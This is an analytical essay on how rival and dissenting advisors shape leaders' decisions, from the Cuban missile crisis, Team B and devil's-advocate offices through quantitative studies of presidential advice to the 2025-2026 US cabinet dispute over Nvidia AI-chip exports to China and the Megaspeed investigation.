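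In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy assembled about a dozen advisors, later known as the Executive Committee. He had removed Dulles and Bissell after the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he brought in his brother Robert and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen to question everyone's arguments. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. At one stage the advisors split into two groups. One wrote the case for an air strike and the other the case for a naval blockade, and then they criticised each other's papers. This resembled dialectical inquiry, except that the advisors mostly believed what they wrote.

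Six days of secrecy gave Kennedy's advisors time to learn things they would have missed if they had decided quickly. Most had begun by favouring an air strike, but the Air Force's tactical commander told Kennedy that even a large strike might not destroy every missile. But none of the advisors knew that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Because advisors on both sides shared these mistakes, their debate could not correct them, as had also happened with the hydrogen bomb.

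Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and six days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. On 27 October, most of Kennedy's full advisory committee opposed trading them for American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy then settled that part of the bargain with a smaller group, and Robert Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would be removed. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, use the missile crisis to illustrate advisors' influence, but they also point out that leaders design their decision-making processes to limit that influence, as Kennedy did on 27 October.

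Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, *Thirteen Days*, presented him as an early opponent of an attack. Sheldon Stern, who worked through the secret recordings, found that he was much more hawkish and that the president resisted many of his advisors on the final Saturday. The debate may have led President Kennedy to choose the blockade, or it may mainly have given him time and reasons to follow his own caution.

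The two episodes also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of rivalry. In 1961 Kennedy was three months into office, and his predecessor had left him a plan and a force of trained exiles. In 1962 he had more experience, photographs of the missile sites and little reason to trust confident planners, and he faced a much more dangerous opponent.

### Official dissenters in Israel and at the CIA

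Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Israel's leaders relied on military intelligence alone to assess whether Egypt would attack. Its head, Eli Zeira, believed Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and missiles that could threaten Israel's air force. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the Southern Command, warned on 1 and 3 October that an Egyptian exercise might conceal preparations for war. His superior did not send the warnings to headquarters. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

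The commission of inquiry recommended more than one source of national assessments, including stronger research departments in the foreign ministry and in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Military intelligence also set up a small review office whose officers write papers against the prevailing view and can take them directly to senior leaders. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely." Outsiders have trouble judging the office's value because its successes would mostly be mistakes that never happened. It did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack from Gaza in October 2023, but it may have helped prevent other surprises in the preceding fifty years.

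Scholars also disagree about which failure the devil's advocate was meant to correct. The usual account of 1973 is that an entire organisation became attached to a theory. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame on Zeira, who he says let his superiors believe that special listening devices were on when he had not ordered their use. If Bar-Joseph is right, a devil's advocate who argued against the theory would not have corrected the distortion unless he had also asked whether the devices were on.

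American intelligence had missed the same attack. On the day the war began, a CIA bulletin still called an Egyptian offensive illogical, and a special estimate predicted that heavy fighting would last no more than a week, but it lasted almost three. Colby's staff tried out his idea of a devil's advocate in January 1974, when one of General Graham's officers played the part at an interagency meeting of China analysts.

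The November 1974 proposal suggested why the idea had stalled despite having so many supporters. The options ranged from a temporary challenger to an office as large as the one that produced the national estimates, and managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. Many also thought that good analysts already challenged each other at every stage. However, in 1973 the CIA had abolished a senior board that reviewed every national estimate and usually had at least one member acting as an informal devil's advocate.

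Richard Shryock, who had led the staff's review of the 1973 failure, thought the challenge should help the analysts more than the policymakers. He wanted an outsider who did not share their preconceptions, owed nothing to colleagues and did not read every daily report. Such a person would notice something the experts had unconsciously left out, even without knowing more than they did. George Carver, who ran the national estimates, replied that majorities are sometimes wrong but it would be rash to assume they always are.

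In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, offered Colby a compromise under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important or clearly controversial, or where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The archives contain no decision by Colby, so historians cannot say whether he rejected the proposal or let officers apply it informally. The CIA returned to the idea after the attacks of September 2001, when its director created a "red cell" to write deliberately unconventional papers.

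### Team B, 1976

Colby's staff had looked for dissenters on any subject, but the critics of American estimates of Soviet strength wanted dissent from people who, like them, thought the estimates were too low. In August 1975 the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. The agencies' own analysts became Team A. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose three groups of outsiders to assess Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

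The groups on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity. People remember the group on Soviet objectives as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members included Daniel Graham, who had pressed for a devil's advocate at the CIA. Its report stated openly that its members had a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and nobody recruited a matching team of people who thought the agencies were too pessimistic.

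The advocates were also unequal. When the two sides met in November 1976, prominent outsiders, including the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, faced much younger government analysts. George's condition of comparable resources was not met because, unusually, the challengers had more prestige and skill in argument than the institution.

Team B rightly criticised the agencies for inferring Soviet intentions mainly from weapons and neglecting what Soviet military writers said about fighting and winning a nuclear war. But it often replaced their assumptions with its own. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it turned out to have. When Team B found no sign of an advanced system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one already, and by that reasoning no finding could have counted as evidence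 against the threat.

The official estimate that winter was more pessimistic than earlier ones, although analysts were already moving in that direction. Somebody leaked the exercise to the press, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, cited its conclusions publicly. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet affairs for the CIA and the State Department, later judged that Team B had been wrong in nearly all its criticisms of the estimates. Pipes maintained that it had been right about Soviet doctrine. Garthoff and Pipes were partly judging different things, because a government can plan to win a nuclear war and still build fewer bombers than its enemies predict.

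The two less famous groups had measurable questions, such as how close a missile would land to its target. The third group had to judge what the Soviet Union wanted, which left far more room for its members' convictions. A rival team may therefore be most useful on a narrow technical question, though this evidence comes from only three exercises in one year.

### The Church's devil's advocate and the number of saints

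Pope John Paul II canonised 482 people, compared with about a hundred by all the earlier popes of the twentieth century. Advocates of assigned dissent often cite the Catholic Church because this increase is popularly attributed to his abolishing the devil's advocate in 1983, which supposedly left nobody to argue against a candidate. He did not abolish the office, and it is doubtful that a lack of opposition caused the increase.

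John Paul II kept the Promoter of the Faith, known as the devil's advocate, but changed his job. Previously the Promoter drew up formal objections and the candidate's lawyer answered them, as in a trial. Since 1983 an official called a relator has supervised a historical study of the candidate's life, and the Promoter has chaired the theologians who assess it. The same reform cut the usual number of miracles required, gave local bishops more of the investigation, and shortened the wait after a candidate's death. Any of these other changes could have raised the number of canonizations even if the Promoter's job had stayed the same.

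Many of the new saints had also passed the main examination long before. Canonisation normally follows an earlier stage, beatification. John Paul canonised martyrs in large groups: 103 from Korea in 1984, 117 from Vietnam in 1988 and 120 from China in 2000. These 340 martyrs made up about 70 per cent of the 482 new saints, and earlier popes had beatified almost all of them while the old devil's advocate was at work.

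John Paul also wanted saints from countries that had few, and he travelled to many of those countries to proclaim them. In a study of saints chosen since 1590, excluding martyrs, the economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary found that John Paul and Benedict XVI chose saints at unusually high rates, even after allowing for the number of candidates available. They linked the choices made since about 1900 to competition with Protestant churches. Because John Paul both changed the procedure and wanted more saints, the rise is weak evidence of how well a devil's advocate restrains a decision.

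### What diplomats and soldiers tell presidents

Case studies tend to focus on failures and famous crises. Robert Schub (2022) studied a wider sample of 61 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, when American leaders considered using force abroad. He collected 382 memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, and divided them into 5,404 statements by 176 speakers. He compared the State Department with the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the White House staff.

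Schub distinguished military information about an adversary, such as its forces and their locations, from political information, such as its leaders' support at home and their willingness to keep fighting. He classified 475 passages by hand and used them to train a program that sorted passages correctly 88 per cent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "approximately".

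State Department officials devoted more of their advice to politics than other officials did. By Schub's simplest measure, which labels each department's advice in a crisis as either political or military, they were about 60 per cent more likely than others to give mainly political advice. The gap shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when he compares departments within the same crisis, although it remains large against Defense and the Joint Chiefs. A finer measure, which scores how political the advice was, shows a significant gap in every version of the analysis. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, for example, Pentagon officials discussed air strikes and mining harbours, while State Department officials discussed how Moscow and Pyongyang would react.

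State Department officials also expressed more uncertainty. Words of doubt made up 5.6 per cent of their advice and 5.0 per cent of everyone else's. The overall gap was small, but when diplomats talked about politics and military advisors talked about military matters, the diplomats used about 38 per cent more of these words. Schub attributes most of this to the subject, because photographs can show how many tanks a country has but not how resolved its government is. A president may easily mistake this difference for a difference in competence. An advisor who knows the number of enemy divisions will sound surer than one who has to guess whether the enemy government will collapse, even if the guess matters more.

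Schub found that civilian leaders at Defense took the more aggressive position in about 30 per cent of the crises, and those at State did in about 25 per cent. In the rest, their positions did not differ in substance. These results do not show the difference many people expect, with diplomats counselling peace and defence officials counselling force. William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposed bombing Cambodia in 1969, while Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, supported it. In 1972 they took opposite sides over bombing North Vietnamese cities.

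Excluding a department may therefore deprive a leader of a kind of information without removing a side from the argument. George W. Bush heard little from the State Department before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and his government badly misjudged the country's politics after Saddam Hussein fell. However, the study covers only advice that reached the president, so its data omit anything filtered out lower down, as the Israeli lieutenant's warnings were.

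### How advisors' opinions move decisions

Who an advisor is predicts whether they will favour force, even if their department does not. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues gathered the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisors from 1947 to 1988, including 791 formal meetings of the National Security Council. The records contain 104,504 statements by 1,134 people.

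The researchers could not interview those people, so they estimated how hawkish each was, meaning how far they favoured force over diplomacy. They used surveys that other scholars had given to American foreign-policy elites during the Cold War. A program learned from the answers how hawkish views varied with background, including party, education, sex, decade of birth, and military or diplomatic experience. It then predicted each participant's views from their biography, adjusting for changes in the parties' positions over time. This avoids the circularity of classing people as hawks because they recommended an attack and then finding that hawks recommend attacks.

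In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' statements asked for information or opinions, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement. In another sample, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people at the 20th.

To see whether this affected policy, the researchers identified 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of them conflictual and 248 cooperative. Conflictual decisions ranged from threats to the use of force. The table gives the number of decisions their models predict for a single meeting when one measure of hawkishness rises from its lowest to its highest value in the data, with everything else held constant.

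| Measure of hawkishness | Conflictual decisions at the lowest value | At the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone who spoke | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Advisors only, weighted by how often they spoke | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president only | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The advisors' views were associated with a threefold difference in the outcome, and the president's views with almost none. These comparisons are between extremes, so the difference between two ordinary meetings would be much smaller. The result for presidents is based on only eight men, too few to rule out an effect of the president's views. The pattern for advisors held both in and outside crises, and under both experienced and inexperienced presidents.

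The study measures whether leaders chose conflict, not whether those choices were wise. It suggests that whoever selects the advisors shapes the result before any debate begins. A president who hears three hawks and one dove has some rivalry among advisors, but the decision will probably still lean towards the hawks. Adding a few people with different backgrounds doesn't necessarily correct biased judgment either. In three large group experiments that Kertzer helped run, groups were as susceptible as individuals to psychological biases that favour conflict, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones.

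According to MIT SSP's seminar summary *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer is continuing this work, now drawing on nearly 700,000 pages of National Security Council minutes, transcripts and briefing papers.

### Which institutions go with miscalculation

Both of these studies deal with one country during the Cold War, while Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) classifies how leaders in 152 countries organised their advice on national security from 1946 to 2015. By his count, states failed to achieve their aims in more than half of the international crises they started after the Second World War. He asked whether the way information reached leaders helped explain these failures.

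Jost asks whether officials can get information to the leader and whether they can see and check each other's information. In what he calls integrated institutions, they can do both, because diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers sit on the bodies that advise the leader and share what they know beforehand. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check the others, so the leader gets plenty of information of doubtful quality. Fragmented institutions keep officials away from the leader's decisions, so officials expect to be ignored and have little reason to look for information. Mastro (2025) notes in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, that Jost spends little time on a fourth, "dictatorial" type because it is rare.

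States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis in which they failed to achieve their main aims. Mastro thinks the most important statistical contribution of the book is its evidence that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than whether a country is a democracy. Some democracies have fragmented institutions and some dictatorships have integrated ones. The result favours competition among advisors, but it is only indirect evidence about rival-advisor structures, because an integrated system lets officials challenge each other without requiring them to argue for opposing choices.

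The case studies suggest how the difference arises. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, approved an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir without a procedure for checking the army's plan against his diplomats' expectations of how other countries would respond. Before India's 1962 war with China, Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined his defence advisors, although they feared that the new border outposts were indefensible. India later created a National Security Council, and Jost credits the fuller information it provided with limiting mistakes in the 2001–2002 confrontation with Pakistan.

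Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* makes a similar comparison within one state. Mao Zedong consulted his officials when he feared a Nationalist invasion from Taiwan in 1962. By the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, he had cut himself off from them, and he wrongly expected an ambush of Soviet troops to make Moscow back down. Siloed institutions contributed to misjudgments in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft.

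Mastro thinks the cases present information as clearer than it was. Officials may also lack the facts or disagree about them, so a leader who hears everyone can still be wrong. Leaders tend to interpret what they hear to fit what they already believe, and they give particular weight to personal impressions, such as how an opponent behaved at a meeting. Mastro also asks how much information is enough in a crisis, and which institutions can assemble it fast enough.

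### Leaders choose their own advisors

The greatest difficulty with all this evidence is a selection problem, because leaders choose both their advisors and how they consult them. If leaders who welcome opposing advice make better decisions, the advice may have helped them, or they may be careful people who would have done well without it.

Suppose that 100 cautious leaders and 100 reckless ones each have to make one major decision. Cautious leaders fail 20 per cent of the time and reckless ones 60 per cent, and rival advisors make no difference to either. But 80 of the cautious leaders set up a rival-advisor structure, compared with 20 of the reckless ones. Of the 100 leaders with the structure, 16 cautious and 12 reckless ones will fail, a rate of 28 per cent. Of the 100 without it, 4 cautious and 48 reckless ones will fail, a rate of 52 per cent. A researcher who could not tell the two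 kinds of leader apart would conclude that the structure cuts failures almost by half, even though it has no effect.

Jost's own explanation for why institutions differ makes this a serious concern. Integrated institutions give officials the knowledge to embarrass or remove a leader, so leaders adopt them when they do not feel threatened by their officials. A secure leader may also have less reason to risk a foreign confrontation, whatever the advice. The error can also run in the other direction. A leader who has just suffered a disaster may adopt rival advisors because he expects more trouble, and they will then look less effective than they are.

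Comparing a leader with himself at different times controls for fixed traits such as temperament. Such comparisons are possible because, by Jost's count, nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. But something usually prompts the change. Mao excluded his officials because he had come to doubt their loyalty, and by 1969 he had spent three years purging them in the Cultural Revolution. That upheaval could have damaged his judgment independently of their exclusion.

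To deal with selection in the American records, Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same presidency, which removes stable differences between presidents, and controlled for the topics under discussion. They also checked whether presidents hired people who thought as they did. Only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in participants' hawkishness was between presidencies, so most presidents heard from people with a wide range of views.

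That check is only as reliable as the estimates of hawkishness. Two retired officers of the same age, party and education get much the same score, even if the president picked one of them for being unusually cautious for a soldier. Presidents know far more about their advisors than a program can infer from biographies, so they can choose them for qualities that the scores don't reflect.

A president might also invite hawks to a meeting, or call on them more often there, because he already intends to act. The researchers therefore also studied 501 months of American history, comparing the average hawkishness of the most senior officials with the number of new military disputes involving the United States. These officials hold their posts whether or not they are invited to a particular meeting. More hawkish officials again went with more conflict. This makes it less likely that invitations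 alone explain the pattern, but the president still appointed those officials.

*Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) treats the criteria leaders use to select officials as a central part of how those officials gain influence, so selection is worth studying as well as correcting for. A leader who sincerely wants rival advisors may benefit from their arguments, but one who has already decided can pick a team as lopsided as Team B to support that decision.

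The ideal test would be a change in advisors that had nothing to do with the leader's plans, such as a sudden death or illness, repeated across many governments. Studies of companies face the same problem. An AI developer whose executives already worry about accidents is more likely to hire independent-minded safety staff and give them access. If such companies have fewer accidents, we cannot tell from the comparison alone how much of the difference is due to the staff.

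## Cabinet rivalry over AI chip exports to China

In 2025 and 2026, members of Donald Trump's Cabinet disagreed about how much American computing power China should be able to buy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, resisted measures that might provoke Beijing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, pressed for tougher enforcement, and the secretaries of state and defense supported him. Trump reportedly heard both positions several times before the government acted. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters in November 2026, when each camp had reason to blame the other.

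### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. Since October 2022 it has limited which AI chips Nvidia, the leading maker, may sell to China, and Nvidia has responded by designing slower chips that comply. The most powerful of these in early 2025 was the H20.

Officials expected to restrict the H20 that spring. NPR, citing two unnamed people, reported that the White House dropped the plan after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club (OPB, 2025). It was unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump there. The administration stopped H20 sales that month anyway, and Nvidia put its lost revenue for the quarter at $2.5 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

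In July the administration changed course. Axios (2025) reported that Huang met Trump and members of Congress, and that Nvidia then announced it would get licences. According to Quartz, Huang had also put his case to Lutnick, who defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August the government agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst, told Fortune (2025) that the licences were part of a truce in the trade war with Beijing. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick to object to the use of export controls as a bargaining chip, since the controls are legally intended to protect national security and foreign policy.

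The H200, a much more powerful chip, came next. Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Lutnick said the president was hearing from "lots of different advisers" about it and would decide himself, adding that Trump understood Xi Jinping, China's leader, "the best". The next month Trump approved sales in return for a 25 per cent charge. At a February 2026 hearing, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026), Lutnick said his department had worked out the licence terms with the State Department. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the limits on the chips' use, he deferred to Trump. A president deciding on such sales would want his commerce secretary's judgment on that question.

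### The case for denial and the case for dependence

Opponents of selling AI chips to China believe that computing power limits what Chinese laboratories can build. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told The Wire China (2025) that frontier AI would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender, and that controls on AI chips should not be negotiable. Opponents also see trading chips for concessions as a bad deal, because Beijing could later withdraw its concessions and Washington could not recover the chips.

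Huang argues that selling China less powerful chips removes its reason to develop its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. *Scoop*, an Axios article by Caputo and Curi (2026), reports that he has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick of this. But Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the United States would not sell China its best chips "under any circumstance" (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*, 2026). He also feared retaliation, with some reason, because China has used its control of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, to put pressure on Washington.

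The disagreement is largely about what Chinese companies would do without American chips. If they would buy Chinese chips instead, a ban sends money to Nvidia's future competitors. If Beijing intends to replace American chips regardless, sales give Chinese laboratories computing power now and do little to keep China dependent on American suppliers. In Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman's *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (2026), a Washington Post article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the more influential people in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia.

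China's behaviour is consistent with either theory. Two months after Trump approved H200 exports to China, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The Chinese government later halted some purchases that Washington had allowed. Beijing may have been refusing to become dependent on American chips. It may also have been protecting its own chipmakers from Nvidia, which would mean Huang was right about the damage Nvidia could do to them.

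Bessent and Lutnick agreed more about chip exports to China than their quarrel suggests. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent accepted the existing limits on sales of older chips to China. He and Lutnick differed over what to do about companies that might be supplying China with banned chips. Huang's theory of dependence justifies selling China weaker chips, not letting it obtain the strongest, so Lutnick's case for restraint rested mainly on the danger of a trade war.

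### Megaspeed and the warning of May 2026

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some to China illegally. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Bessent's side wanted to put it on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that threaten national security. Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods to organisations on the list.

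The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint chronology of the investigation in November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. According to the summary in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead because the inquiry had become criminal.

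Unnamed officials described a more troubled handover. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) excerpts a New York Times report about an email from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to the investigators. Teter asked about the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had allowed him to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have tainted the inquiry, and the government moved it to the Justice Department to protect it. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that staff then had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler.

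Some evidence also favours Kessler. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites an unnamed Commerce official who said that Kessler told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book" hours after they forwarded him the emails. The department says it did so. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

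In May 2026, shortly before Trump visited China, senior officials, including Lutnick, received a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American intelligence suspected the executive of working for China, which China denies. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen the drafting. Citing unnamed sources, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that the memo drew on surveillance and the smuggling investigation. Huang later acknowledged the relationship, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security secrets were compromised. The relationship mattered to the chip decisions because Huang was one of the president's main sources of advice on them.

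Rubio reportedly also warned Trump in person on Air Force One, before Huang joined the delegation at a refuelling stop in Alaska. During the trip, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Nvidia had already disclosed one H200 licence in February, which makes the timing less damning. In November Trump said intelligence officials might have shown him the memo, but that it "didn't make much of an impact on me". The same day, he said he had not heard about it at the time of the trip.

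### Three approvals, six months

Caputo and Curi based their account of what followed on six unnamed people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. By this account, Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. After the memo, Bessent, defense secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, and the two refused. One official said that Lutnick had met the president privately to change his mind about the limits.

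*Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an Axios article on the confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick, reports that the question also stalled at a lower level. Other officials repeatedly warned Kessler about Megaspeed at meetings of the departments' deputies, and he replied that the decision was the secretary's. The article also reports that Huang met Lutnick in late July, between the first two reported approvals. The meeting alone does not show why Commerce had not acted.

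On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Bessent, Lutnick, Hegseth, Rubio and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met in the White House Situation Room. Bessent reportedly asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The others sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree, then muttered that he needed to check with the president. The others thought he had used such checks to reverse earlier decisions, so one of them proposed going to the president that day.

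In the Oval Office at about five o'clock, Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war, and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and his colleagues told him the president had already decided. When Caputo and Curi published their article six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

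Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, denied the Situation Room exchange, saying the two secretaries "had no such conversation". She did not immediately comment on the other claims.

The delay is better supported than the accounts of scenes in the White House. On 13 November Bessent said on television that Treasury, Defense, State and the trade representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Three days later Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the measure to avoid a blow-up with China. The Washington Post also reported that Trump had previously told Lutnick to pursue restrictions and that Lutnick had resisted. However, the claim that Trump gave clear approval three times still depends on unnamed sources, most of whom probably wanted the controls.

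"The pen" was a simplification, because an interagency committee decides who goes on the list. State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the committee consults Treasury when appropriate. Of the four bodies Bessent named, only State and Defense are listed members. But Commerce leads the committee and publishes the additions, and by Axios's count it had not added a company in more than a year. Bessent could argue with Lutnick in front of the president, but Treasury could not list Megaspeed itself.

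### A rule that Commerce attributed to its rivals

On 15 November, ten days after the Oval Office meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on renting out advanced chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often use it in a data centre in another country. According to the bureau, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed that it be issued.

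Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million on Commerce's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

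Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the attribution as a sign that Commerce had been dragged "kicking and screaming" into issuing the rule. Commerce may also have wanted to avoid blame if China retaliated, since Trump and both secretaries were about to leave for talks in Asia. Either way, the president's aides had gotten around Commerce's control of the drafting by moving it to the departments that wanted the rule.

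Having the winning side draft the rule also carried risks. Morrison Foerster found that some provisions were unexpected and would have major effects on many industries, and that the rule made contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers had been legal. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule took effect on 19 November, so businesses had to comply before the government had heard their objections.

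Trump still sounded undecided the morning after the announcement. He told reporters that one view was not to insult China and the other was to "do what you have to do", and added, "You can't say either is wrong or right." He said he would make a decision, although his administration had just issued the rule. The next day he called the dispute "two lines of thought" and said his advisors had handled it very well.

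Commerce listed Megaspeed on 24 November, nineteen days after the Oval Office meeting and more than six months after the memo. It also listed six related entities and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which called its own listing erroneous. The dates come from Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, a digest of press coverage. McGuire thought the listing might add little because Commerce had left out a key part of the rule.

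### Huang's return and the inquiries in Congress

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Bessent said on television that Nvidia's board should look for a successor outside the company. Trump said having Huang back "certainly isn't a bad idea". On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. It said input from "senior levels" of the American government had left it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said he had spoken to the board himself.

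Here the board made the decision and government officials advised it. The board could not read the intelligence, so it had to trust whoever described it. The assurance might have reflected a careful review by the agencies or the opinion of a president who had already spoken up for Huang. Some officials were worried about his return, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it did not resolve the problem. The board was under pressure from a president whose administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell, so it had reason to accept his assurance even if it had doubts.

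By then several committees of Congress were asking for evidence. On 12 November, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the leading Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee, opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Lutnick's family finances are under separate scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), though this does not show that they influenced his advice.

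On 1 December Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for about twelve hours. In his prepared statement he said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Both statements may be true, since other companies could have diverted the chips. Brian Mast, a Republican, said the phrases he heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

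The Senate Banking Committee wanted to question Lutnick. Commerce at first described a private, transcribed interview under oath. After the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened a subpoena, Lutnick said on 2 December that he would testify publicly on 17 December. The White House denied that it had told him not to.

### Where the advice became distorted

If the unnamed officials are right about Lutnick's private meeting with Trump, he made his case when nobody could answer it. Rubio, on the other side, also used private access. He warned Trump about Huang on a plane, without Lutnick or Huang there to respond, and Trump remembers little or nothing of it. The Oval Office meeting of 5 November came much closer to the process Alexander George had in mind, because both sides spoke in front of the president and could answer each other before he chose. Musk was an exception, since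 he gave his opinion by telephone and runs a company that competes with Chinese AI developers.

Trump knew that Nvidia's Huang wanted to sell chips, and could discount his claims about Chinese dependence accordingly. But the formal models of biased advice require the leader to know roughly how strong an advisor's bias is, and the memo was directly relevant to that. If Trump never took in its contents, he was still judging Huang's advice as that of an ordinary salesman. Investigators also relied on Nvidia. They needed its records to find out where its chips had gone, while its lawyer was asking their boss about the case.

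Commerce had the strongest objection to the policy but also had to enforce it, so it could still affect the outcome after losing the argument. Destler had raised this problem about George's system. After each approval, other officials apparently believed that Commerce would act, then discovered that nothing had happened. A written order with a deadline would have revealed the failure within days.

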